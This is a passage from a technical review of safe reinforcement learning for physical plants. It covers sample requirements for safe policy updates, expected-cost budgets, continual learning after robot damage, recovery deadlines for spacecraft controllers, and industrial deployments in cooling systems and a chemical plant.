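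The squared term in the constraint accounts for the curvature that CPO's linear approximation misses. It is large enough if 1/h exceeds the fastest rate at which the slope of V can change. (The printed lemma bounds the slope itself, but its inequality requires a bound on how fast the slope changes.) For the cost 10θ², this rate is 20, so h = 0.04 is small enough, since 1/h = 25. With α = 20, the first update from θ = 1 can reach at most 1.33, where the cost is 17.7. The second can reach at most 1.40, where the cost is 19.5. The cost approaches the budget of 20 without exceeding it.

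This calculation assumes exact values of V and its gradients, which the learner must estimate by running the current policy. The safety result requires at least

2σ² ln(1/δ)/M²

episodes per update, where σ is the largest possible discounted cost of an episode. M is a margin that shrinks as the policy approaches its budget. A second requirement covers the error in the gradient. If both hold, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

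Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF in a simulated room with five obstacles, using one robot that could move in any direction and another that had to steer. With the first robot's settings and δ = 0.01, meeting the first requirement alone would take about 360,000 episodes for a small update, even if the policy were as far within its budget as possible. The researchers used 100 episodes, so the experiment tested the update rule under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

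| Method | Safe policies during training, first robot | Safe policies during training, steered robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

CPO and RL-SGF differed very little in safety. On the first robot, CPO produced about nine unsafe policies and RL-SGF about three, out of 7,500 across five runs. RL-SGF also earned more reward, especially on the steered robot, which usually started with an unsafe policy. With 400 episodes per update instead of 100, RL-SGF produced no unsafe policies on the first robot. But these counts rely on estimated costs, so a policy close to its cost limit could be misclassified.

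A policy that counts as safe in this test can still collide. Without discounting, the constraint limits the chance of a collision to β times the number of steps. The first robot had β = 0.01 and 50 steps, which allows collisions in up to half of all episodes. The steered robot had β = 0.05, which gives a limit of 250% and so no limit at all. The discount of 0.98 weakens the constraint further, because a collision at the last step counts only about a third as much as one at the start.

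### One machine does not run the average

All of these methods limit expected cost. As the first section showed, a policy can meet such a limit even if all its violations fall in one rare run, but that run may destroy the machine. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, each step outside the safety limits costs 1, and the budget is 20. A policy causes no violations in 99 of 100 runs, but in the other it wrecks the plant at the first step, leaving it outside the safety limits for all 1,000 steps. The policy's expected cost is 1,000/100 = 10, half the budget.

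If each run independently has this 1% risk, a machine has a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs and about an even chance of surviving 69. With runs of 15 seconds, as in the quadruped experiments, 69 runs take about 17 minutes. The policy still satisfies its constraint, because the constraint is an average over runs that assumes each run starts with an intact plant, even if the previous run wrecked it.

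At Δ = 0.05, the PLS theorem lets an engineer be 95% sure that every setting PLS tries has an average cost of at most 20, but a setting can stay within that limit and still cause a wreck every hundred runs.

Rare disasters also make the measured cost unreliable. PLS averages 20 episodes at a time, and this policy has an 82% chance of completing all 20 without a wreck, which gives a measured cost of zero. If a wreck does occur, the measured cost is at least 50. Neither result is close to the true value of 10, so the Gaussian noise that the theorem assumes describes this plant poorly. Even with 100 episodes, the number RL-SGF used, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no wreck.

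Engineers can tighten the budget until it caps the chance of a wreck at, say, one in 10,000 runs. But confirming by trials alone that one policy meets this limit, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 runs without a wreck. Engineers would have to repeat the trials each time the learner changed its policy, unless they had a model to carry the earlier evidence over. Counting near misses toward the budget, as CPO's safety margin does, gives earlier warning, but the risk estimate then depends on how well a learned model predicts danger.

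An expected-cost budget suits harm that accumulates and can be repaired, such as wear, heat or wasted energy. It can also suit a large fleet whose owner accepts losing some machines.

### Learning without restarts

PLS, CPO and RL-SGF evaluate policies over separate episodes. For the first robot, RL-SGF used 1,500 updates of 100 episodes each. If each reset took half a minute, the resets alone would take 52 days on a physical plant.

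Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how to learn without restarts, but leave open how to keep each run safe. After each update, their primal-dual algorithm continues from the plant's current state and estimates the next update from there.

The learner is meant to find a policy that performs well from the original starting state, but its data now begin at a different state. The group proves that the new estimate still points in a useful direction if the plant would visit similar states from either starting point. A rough estimate is enough early in learning, when there is a lot to improve, but near the best policy the visits from the two starting points must match much more closely.

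They match best if the plant's starting state soon stops affecting its behaviour and the learner gives enough weight to later steps. In the paper's example, a plant that needs 50 steps to come close to its long-run behaviour requires a discount factor of about 0.99. According to the paper, this number of steps is hard to estimate in practice. An alternative condition depends on how often the plant visits its rarest state, which can be almost never if the policy is meant to avoid dangerous states.

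In a simulation, a point had to cross a room full of circular obstacles without knowing where they were. With the initial safety penalty set high to discourage risky exploration, the point reached its goal after about 750 steps without a restart. The share of time spent outside the obstacles always stayed above the required 99%. However, the method still let the point enter obstacles several times and move back out, which a physical robot could not do.

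The group's formal definition of safety is stricter than this time average because it limits the chance of ever leaving the safe set. This definition is hard to meet through a discounted constraint. For 99% safety over 100 steps with the simulation's discount of 0.95, the theory requires a policy whose chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most about three in a million.

The results on how quickly the plant forgets its start also assume ergodicity, which fails on any plant that can break.

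## Damaged robots and faulty actuators: learning again after the plant changes

A damaged plant can still be usable if its controller learns the new dynamics in time. A robot that has lost a leg may be able to crawl, and a spacecraft with a weak thruster may be able to turn. But the damage that makes this learning necessary can also invalidate the safety proof, the backup controller and the data both were based on.

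On the one-dimensional plant, next x = 1.2x + u, the motor can hold a tilt of up to 0.75. If damage raises the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.3, the tilt grows by 0.3|x| per step without control, and the motor can hold it only up to 0.15/0.3 = 0.50. A plant at x = 0.6, which was inside the certified set before the damage, can then no longer be kept within the limit of 1. Even if the controller immediately pushes back at full strength, x rises to 0.63, then 0.669, and passes 1 on the seventh step, 0.14 seconds later.

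Learning can help only in states that the motor can still hold. Before the damage, the policy u = −0.3x shrank the tilt x by 10% per step. On the damaged plant, it leaves the tilt unchanged, so the old Lyapunov certificate fails. Raising the gain from 0.3 to 0.5 makes small tilts shrink by 20% per step.

### Keeping old skills and old limits

If engineers later repair the plant, the controller will need its old skills again. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine this requirement with safety in one formal problem. They call each fixed set of conditions a task, such as running with the front leg missing. The plant passes through a series of tasks in an order that the learner does not control. During task τ, the learner looks for the policy π that will

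maximise R_τ(π)

subject to R_κ(π) ≥ R_κ(π_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ,

and C_κ(π) ≤ d_κ for every earlier task κ and for the current task.

R_κ(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π on task κ, C_κ(π) is its expected discounted cost, and d_κ is that task's cost budget. π_κ is the best policy the learner found when training on task κ, and ε is the amount of forgetting the designer tolerates. The policy must meet these conditions from every starting state, and if there are several kinds of cost, each has its own budget.

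The cost constraint applies from the start of a new task, when the learner has no data about that task. As the first section showed, no learner can guarantee safety at that point without prior knowledge.

The constraints can also contradict each other. If damage reverses the motor, the same tilt needs opposite commands before and after the damage, so a policy must know which task it is in, as well as x, to be safe in both. Raising the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.3 creates no such conflict, because u = −0.5x works on both plants. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, likewise found in simulation that one policy could learn to handle every version of a robot when only its mass or friction changed, so they removed whole limbs instead.

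### Elastic weight consolidation and two variants

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a widely used method against catastrophic forgetting. It lets a neural network learn a new task but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier ones. The network minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the policy's past actions with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change what the policy does. After several tasks, the learner adds up one such penalty for each.

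Suppose the policy on the one-dimensional plant has one weight, its gain k, which was 0.3 before the damage. If the loss on the damaged plant is ½(k − 0.5)², training without a penalty moves k to 0.5. With a penalty of λF = 1, k stops at 0.4, and the tilt shrinks by 10% per step. With λF = 9, k stops at 0.32, and the tilt shrinks by only 2% per step. Strong protection of the old policy therefore slows recovery on the damaged plant.

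EWC also protects the old policy's behaviour, safe or not. Coursey and colleagues tried two ways to make PPO with EWC safer. Safe EWC replaces the reward r with r − βC, where C is the cost of the step and β is 5. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged and divides each past action's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 plus its cost, so that the network can more easily change weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

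CF-EWC has little effect when the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, because dividing a contribution by 1 plus the cost then reduces it by at most half. It also does not discourage violations in the current task.

### Three simulated benchmarks

The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot with a front leg, a back leg and six motors. It earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 metres per second. It starts intact, loses a leg after a million steps, regains it after another million, and so on through eight stages. When a leg is missing, its measurements disappear and commands to its motors do nothing, and without the back leg the robot has to crawl.

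The ant is a four-legged robot with eight motors and a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. It goes through the same sequence but loses both front legs or both back legs at once. In both benchmarks the cost measures only speed, so falling does not increase it. A robot that has not learned to run also rarely exceeds the limit, so a poor policy looks safe.

In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robotic arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, with the task changing every two million steps. A coffee mug stands at a random position between the arm and its goal, and the arm can observe that position. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat, and the episode continues after the mug tips over.

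### Less cost, more forgetting

The table shows Coursey and colleagues' results for the half-cheetah, averaged over tasks and five random seeds per method. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID combine PPO with the primal-dual penalty from the previous section. Experience replay mixes old data into each update. The forgetting score is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of what the learner had gained on that task.

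| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

CPO, which limits the expected cost at each update, had a total cost 93% lower than PPO's. But it lost 59% of its gains between visits to a task, while PPO lost 24%. The group sees results like this as a sign of a fundamental tension between safety and remembering.

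Results from the other safe methods make that conclusion doubtful. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID cut the cost by about 90% and forgot little or no more than PPO. CPO builds on TRPO, and in this test its network was four times as wide as theirs and its learning rate more than three times as high. Any of these differences, rather than its constraint, could explain its forgetting.

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost and forgot less than PPO, but earned about a fifth less reward. The penalty suits this benchmark. The reward per step is roughly the robot's speed, so the robot earns about 3.2 points per step at the speed limit. Speeding incurs a 5-point penalty, so it gives a higher net reward than staying at the limit only above about 8.2 metres per second.

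Safe EWC's cost advantage over CPO is uncertain because the standard deviation of its cost, 452, was larger than the mean. In the per-task results from Coursey and colleagues (2025), about 86% of the overall difference came from the task with the front leg missing, where Safe EWC had a cost of 17 and CPO 630. They attribute this gap to the Safe EWC robot running more slowly.

The evidence from the ant is clearer. Safe EWC's cost was 312 and CPO's was 886, with much less variation between runs and almost equal rewards. The forgetting scores are less informative here because most methods were still improving near the end of the sequence. What several methods learned on the intact ant also helped them move the damaged one, and vice versa. Experience replay ran out of memory on this benchmark and on the arm.

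The group also tried adding the cost directly to the network's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest this worked badly because the term was too weak. But the results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the term probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient.

### A mug between the arm and its task

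The arm benchmark shows how much safety can reduce success when it conflicts more directly with the tasks. Success is the average share of tasks completed during learning.

| Method | Success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
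| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC kept the cost to less than a quarter of PPO's but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. A likely reason is its large penalty. With β = 5, a mug lying flat subtracts 450 points per step, or up to 225,000 over a 500-step episode. The learner can avoid most of this penalty by staying away from the mug, but the mug stands in front of the goal. Low forgetting means little here because the learner had hardly any skill to lose.

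CPO kept most of its success while incurring 61% of PPO's cost, but the costs varied so much that five seeds are too few to establish the ranking. The standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its mean.

The forgetting scores measure only lost reward or success, so Coursey and colleagues also examined safety violations around each task change to see whether learners forget how to be safe. Under CPO, violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose again when the button task came back. The group interprets this as catastrophic forgetting of the safety constraint.

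That explanation fits the second visit better than the first. On the first visit, the arm had never practised reaching for the button without hitting the mug, so it had no skill to forget. Safe EWC had no spikes, but its low success rate suggests that it often avoided the task. In the running benchmarks, violations rose at the start of new tasks with every method.

### What the tests assume

All of these results come from simulation, and the budgets are soft, so the learner may exceed them and continue. At 50 decisions a second, a million steps on each version of the half-cheetah would take 5.6 hours per version. A real robot would have to survive most of that time with a policy still unsuited to its damaged body.

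The simulator also signals when the task changes. EWC needs this signal to store the old weights and begin protecting them at the right time. Someone who assigns a new job to an arm can provide it, but a leg can break without warning. Coursey and colleagues suggest using fault detection, and a mismatch monitor like the one in Real-DRL could also provide the signal. If the detector missed a fault, the learner could overwrite the unprotected old policy.

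Even perfect detection would not make the first steps after the damage safe, because the controller would still be using the policy it learned on the intact plant. EWC can affect only later updates.

### Tightening the limits before a change

Some changes can be forecast, and a controller can prepare for them by becoming more cautious. Suppose the coefficient of the one-dimensional plant is forecast to rise from 1.2 to 1.3. The controller must bring the tilt below 0.50 before the rise. At full strength, this takes 18 steps (0.36 seconds) from x = 0.74 and 9 steps from x = 0.70, so the forecast is useful only if it arrives at least that early.

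*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies this idea to simulated driving. Its method, LILAC+, describes driving conditions by traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise. It forecasts the most likely sequence of conditions from how often each set has followed another, and changes the safety rules in three ways.

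1. If it expects denser or more aggressive traffic, it requires larger gaps and lower closing speeds.
2. It divides the expected speed of change by an estimate of how fast the learner can adapt. If this ratio ρ is above 1, it tightens the rules further. The estimate comes from the largest recent change that the system handled without using its fallback.
3. It turns the remaining cost budget B into a limit on the cost of the next action:

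limit = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1)).

N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and the designer chooses α and β. With B = 10 and N = 100, the basic limit is 0.1 per step. If R = 1, ρ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, the limit falls to 0.033. But if every violation has a cost of 1, both limits forbid all violations, so the formula makes a difference only for costs that vary in degree.

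A filter then replaces any action that breaks one of these rules. The results below are averages over 30 runs of the hardest test, merging onto a motorway under strongly changing conditions.

| Controller | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Most of the improvement came from having any constraints at all. Adapting them removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by 8%. Violations seem to have fallen further because the car was cautious at better times. It was not more cautious overall, since it kept slightly less clearance on average with LILAC+ than with the fixed constraints. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the method still needs testing against stronger baselines.

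The detector in these tests read the current conditions directly from the simulator, so the tests do not show how well the method works when it has to infer them. The formal assurance also requires accurate forecasts, correctly constructed rules, and at least one permitted action or a workable fallback. A follow-up paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), infers the conditions from observations and reports fewer collisions across a range of change intensities. The method generally remained effective on road layouts not used in training, including intersections and a racetrack.

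Forecasting works for traffic, weather and gradual wear, but a model based on past transitions cannot predict a part's first failure because those transitions include no example of it.

### How long to let a controller recover

After a sudden fault, a controller may need to move the plant to find out what has changed. The plant may leave its normal range during this time, and a strict monitor will then switch to the backup before the controller has had time to adapt. In spaceflight, the backup is often a safe mode that suspends the mission. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, a project summary from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that unnecessary switches to safe mode harm mission performance.

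Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this problem on a simulated spacecraft. The controller uses Rapid Motor Adaptation, which infers hidden properties of the plant while it runs and adjusts the commands accordingly. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive method recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

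These rates apply to faults within the range used for training. Outside that range, a retrained version recovered from 57–67% of faults. Adding four times as much data from inside the range made the results worse, so the variety of the training faults mattered more than their number.

The spacecraft's monitor originally stayed in safe mode once triggered, and Shojaei found that this could suppress even a capable controller. He therefore added a recovery deadline, giving the controller a limited time to adapt before the monitor intervenes. With the deadline, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous", and the monitor still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

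### Setting the deadline with conformal prediction

Shojaei's recovery deadline uses split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past results into a bound on the next one.

1. They simulate n faults that they did not use for training and record how long the controller takes to recover from each.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the times from shortest to longest.
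3. They take the time at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the deadline.

With 99 recorded recoveries and an error rate of α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. The next recovery time is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions relative to the recorded ones, so it has a 95% chance of being within the deadline. This argument needs no model of the plant or the neural network, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that the recorded recoveries and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. The minimum number of recorded recoveries rises from 19 for α = 0.05 to 999 for α = 0.001.

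The 95% is the probability that the controller recovers before the deadline, so it limits how often the monitor interrupts a controller that would have succeeded. The plant could still break a safety limit while the monitor waits, and the 95% does not bound the probability of this.

If engineers count failed recoveries as infinitely long, a controller that recovers from 94.4% of faults has no finite recovery deadline with 95% coverage. If they exclude failed recoveries, they get a finite deadline, but the guarantee applies only to faults from which the controller can recover.

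Coverage is also an average over all faults. If 90% of faults are mild and the controller always recovers from them before the deadline, coverage is 95% even when it recovers in time from only half of the severe faults, which matter most. The 95% is also an average over the samples of recoveries that could have been recorded. The real coverage of a deadline set from 99 recoveries typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

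A learner that keeps changing can break exchangeability by itself, because its old recovery times come from a policy it no longer uses. A new kind of fault also breaks exchangeability, as does a second fault on a plant already weakened by the first. JPL notes that engineers have traditionally designed spacecraft fault protection to handle only one fault at a time.

Online versions of conformal prediction adjust their bounds as errors occur. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) develops one for controllers that adapt their model of the plant. This approach suits model errors, which a controller can measure at every step. It is harder to use for recovery times, because a machine may have only a few serious faults while it is in service.

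### The physical deadline

The plant's dynamics set another deadline, which depends on the plant's state when the fault occurs. Suppose a fault reverses the motor of the one-dimensional plant, so that next x = 1.2x − u, while the controller still uses u = −0.3x. Every correction pushes the wrong way, and the tilt grows by half at each step. From x = 0.1, it reaches 0.51 after four steps and 0.76 after the fifth, where the motor can no longer recover it. The controller therefore has 0.08 seconds to detect the reversal from x = 0.1, and 0.2 seconds from x = 0.01. A statistical deadline of eight steps would be soon enough only from x = 0.01.

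Intervening in time does not help if the backup relies on the same faulty part. A backup designed for the old wiring would push the tilt outwards at full strength. *RESCUE* (2026) studied how much the available responses matter for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In one set of 66 failures, continuing or starting a recovery routine could have met the study's criterion for a rescue in 34, but neither response was enough in the other 32. When a rescue was possible, the monitors' alarms often came too late for it to work.

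A model of the plant can provide a deadline that depends on the plant's state. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proves that a recovery controller works from a certain region and lets the main controller act freely as long as a switch into that region is still possible. Only the recovery controller needs an accurate model, but after damage that model has to describe the damaged plant.

If engineers know the form of the plant's equations but not some of the numbers in them, they can sometimes calculate a limit on the recovery time. In an example in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), the plant started outside its safe set and the theory guaranteed a return within 2.324 seconds. The adaptive controller brought the plant back in 0.528 seconds and kept it inside. A controller without a margin for the unknown numbers brought it back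 in 0.707 seconds, but the plant soon left the safe set again, and a monitor that stopped at the first return would have counted this as a recovery.

Another precaution is to test the recovered policy before giving it back its job. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) allows a fixed number of trials after a hidden change in the actuators. It then estimates the strength G of each actuator and multiplies the commands by E[G]/E[G²], where E is the average over the remaining uncertainty. If full strength and half strength are equally likely, the factor is 0.75/0.625 = 1.2. The method then predicts the policy's total reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and deploys the policy only if

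μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

is above a required minimum. Otherwise it uses a fallback policy. With α = 0.05, μ = 100 and σ = 10, this lower bound is 56. The bound is valid only if the model's predictions are well calibrated, and it concerns performance on the task. A safety limit would need its own test.

All of these methods need some description of the possible damage, whether as a range of simulated faults or as unknown numbers in an equation. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides on damaged aircraft, Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. He points out that engineers who assume an aircraft may lose any part of one flight surface still have to ask whether the part came off cleanly or is flapping.

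## Cooling systems and chemical plants: what operators and regulators allow

The quadrupeds learned on hardware for only minutes at a time, but companies have run machine-learning controllers for months on cooling systems and a chemical plant. The companies relied on limits set by operators, the conventional controllers already in place, and people who could switch the new controller off, rather than on a proof of lifetime safety.

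These controllers differ in when their policies change, which determines how closely they resemble the learners in the previous sections. A frozen controller stops learning before it takes over the plant. A periodically retrained controller keeps one policy for a day or a month, until engineers replace it with one trained on newer data. A continually learning controller updates its policy while it runs the plant.

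### When each controller learned

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and human operators decided whether to apply them. By August 2018, the system was applying the settings itself at several data centres, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a post by its designers, describes how it works. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. It then applies the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that meet the safety constraints.

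Gamble and Gao attribute the system's improvement to additional data. A graph in their post shows the number of training examples growing from about 12 million to over 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. The networks must therefore have trained on new data during that period, but Gamble and Gao do not say how often this happened or whether engineers tested each new version before using it.

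It is also disputed whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than a predictive one. However, a paper by engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane calls its own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, so the data-centre system probably belongs to the same family of algorithms.

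That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), gives the clearest account of learning on a working plant. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran the chillers that produce cold water for air conditioning on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. An ensemble of neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights predicted the effects of each possible action. The team retrained the ensemble every day on the data collected so far, so BCOOLER was a periodically retrained controller with a very short period.

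BCOOLER also explored on the live plant. In a randomly chosen share of its decisions, it favoured actions that might save energy but whose effects were uncertain. Its networks learned from stored records, and in that sense the economics survey is right to describe the agent as trained offline. But those records grew every day and included the results of BCOOLER's own experiments. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the process as essentially policy iteration on the real system, repeatedly measuring how well a policy works and then improving it.

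The team needed this exploration because the networks learned little from the plant's older records. The conventional controller had followed fixed rules and often used the same settings, so networks trained on its data learned to ignore the actions and predict energy use from the plant's state alone. The team eventually trained only on BCOOLER's data, although it had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. PLS, the method that tunes two targets for a policy trained on records, has the same weakness when the records lack variety.

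The third plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The controller has to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not achieved this, so operators set two valves by hand. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), to control the valves instead.

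Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three stages. The algorithm first learned in a simulator. Engineers then refined the policy while operators entered its proposed valve settings by hand. Finally, the policy controlled the column directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A new version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, with changes based on data from the first run. This suggests that each version stayed fixed while it ran, although Yokogawa never explicitly rules out learning on the plant.

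Yokogawa (2023), which announced the controller's official adoption, gives a slightly different history, claiming that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and engineers replaced it anyway. But then the almost year-long run that followed would be evidence for the new version, not for a single frozen policy that coped with a changed plant. Yokogawa's later, undated account describes the controller as a routine part of operations and mentions that staff are building another version.

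### From operators' limits to human override

All three plants began by restricting what the controller could do. Google kept its system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this meant giving up some energy savings. At Yokkaichi, the controller could move only two valves. BCOOLER chose 12 settings at a time and could never break any of the 59 constraints on its actions.

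Luo and colleagues found that these constraints were hard to write. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others banned actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The team worked with Trane to relax such rules.

The next layer of protection checks each action. BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate actions within its constraints, then used its networks to predict whether each would break any of 24 further limits on measured quantities, such as water temperatures and flow rates. The building's management system then checked the chosen action and could alter it before passing it to the equipment. Google's system likewise checks actions in the cloud and again at the data centre, against a separate list of constraints.

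These checks resemble safety filters, but some of them change as the controller learns. BCOOLER's 59 action constraints and the building's checks did not depend on what the networks had learned, while the 24 predictions changed with every retraining. Luo and colleagues promise only that BCOOLER respects the limits on predicted values if the predictions are correct, and they permitted a small amount of violation.

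To allow for errors in the predictions, BCOOLER accepted an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of the ensemble, σ is the standard deviation between its networks, u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 12 °C and α is 2. An action with a predicted peak of 11.6 °C and σ = 0.1 passes, because the cautious estimate is 11.8 °C. An action with a predicted peak of 11.4 °C and σ = 0.5 fails, because its cautious estimate is 12.4 °C. Google's system similarly discards actions in which it has low confidence.

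This threshold works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Networks trained on the same uninformative records can make the same mistake, which leaves σ small. The early versions that ignored their actions show how this could happen. Luo's team detected that fault with a different test. They changed one setting in a recorded situation, such as raising a chiller's temperature target by 0.5 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what cooling engineers expected. The combined score on many such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

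If these checks fail, the plant can return to conventional control. Google's system switches automatically after a violation, and does so gradually to avoid sudden changes. At Yokkaichi, operators can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, and the plant has separate safety instrumentation. This fallback resembles Simplex, but confidence in it comes from experience with the conventional controller, not from a calculated region from which that controller can recover. Switching only after a violation would be too late on the one-dimensional plant, but it can be acceptable on a cooling system if the first violation is a slightly warm room or pipe.

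Human override is the last layer, and it is practical for the cooling controllers because they act only once every five minutes. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second would make 15,000 in that time. Google's operators can take back control whenever they choose. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa does not mention any stop and describes the 35 days as consecutive.

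Those calls also show a weakness of human override. An operator has to decide whether an unfamiliar action is a clever solution or a fault. The Yokkaichi staff now feel comfortable leaving the AI in control, and one rates its reliability at 100%. That confidence may be justified, but it makes an operator less likely to step in if a later version does something strange.

### Savings and who measured them

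| | Google data centres | Two commercial sites | Yokkaichi column |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy changed | With new data, interval not given | Daily retraining | New versions, apparently frozen in use |
| Reported period | Nine months | Three months per site | 35 days, then almost a year |
| Saving | 12% at first, later about 30% | 9% on the campus, 13% in the mixed-use building | 40% less steam |
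| Compared with | Performance before AI control | Conventional controller on alternate days | Manual control |
| Reported by | Google and DeepMind | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Yokogawa and the plant's owner |

The organisations that built or used the controllers supplied all of these figures. The commercial trials have the strongest design. The team ran BCOOLER and the conventional controller on alternate days and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They excluded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result. Trane had also tuned the conventional controller, which made it harder to beat.

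The rise in Google's savings from 12% to 30% is weaker evidence of learning, because a comparison with the past cannot separate the effect of better networks from the effects of changes in weather or equipment. BCOOLER's savings also grew during its trial, but Luo and colleagues list three possible reasons: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for optimisation.

The safety results are reported less precisely than the savings. BCOOLER stayed within most limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller, and some violations by both occurred because the limits were too tight. The team paused one experiment in August. They discovered some data faults only when they noticed that BCOOLER was no longer controlling the plant. Yokogawa reports stable operation without problems while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C.

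A long trial can also contain relatively few decisions. Running on alternate days for three months, BCOOLER made about 13,000 decisions, as many as a controller running at 50 decisions a second makes in just over four minutes. Its trials are better evidence about seasonal changes, drifting sensors and dirty heat exchangers than about rare errors in individual actions. The economics survey classes these trials as field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

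### Why approval suits a fixed design

An assessor approves a particular machine design based on tests of that design. A new policy can behave differently in any state, so it needs new evidence. Yokogawa's sequence of simulation, supervised use and direct control fits this practice well, because engineers can repeat it for each version and keep the old one in case the new one fails.

Daily retraining already makes the approach difficult. Each BCOOLER policy made at most 288 decisions before it was replaced. Even if all 288 were independent and free of violations, they would show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate was below about 1% per decision. If a policy changes at every step, each version produces only one result.

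An assessor can avoid this problem by approving something that stays the same. This could be the learning procedure, with proof that every policy it can produce is safe, or a fixed safeguard that keeps the plant safe whatever the learner proposes. Both are possible under European law, but the second is much easier.

### What the Machinery Regulation permits

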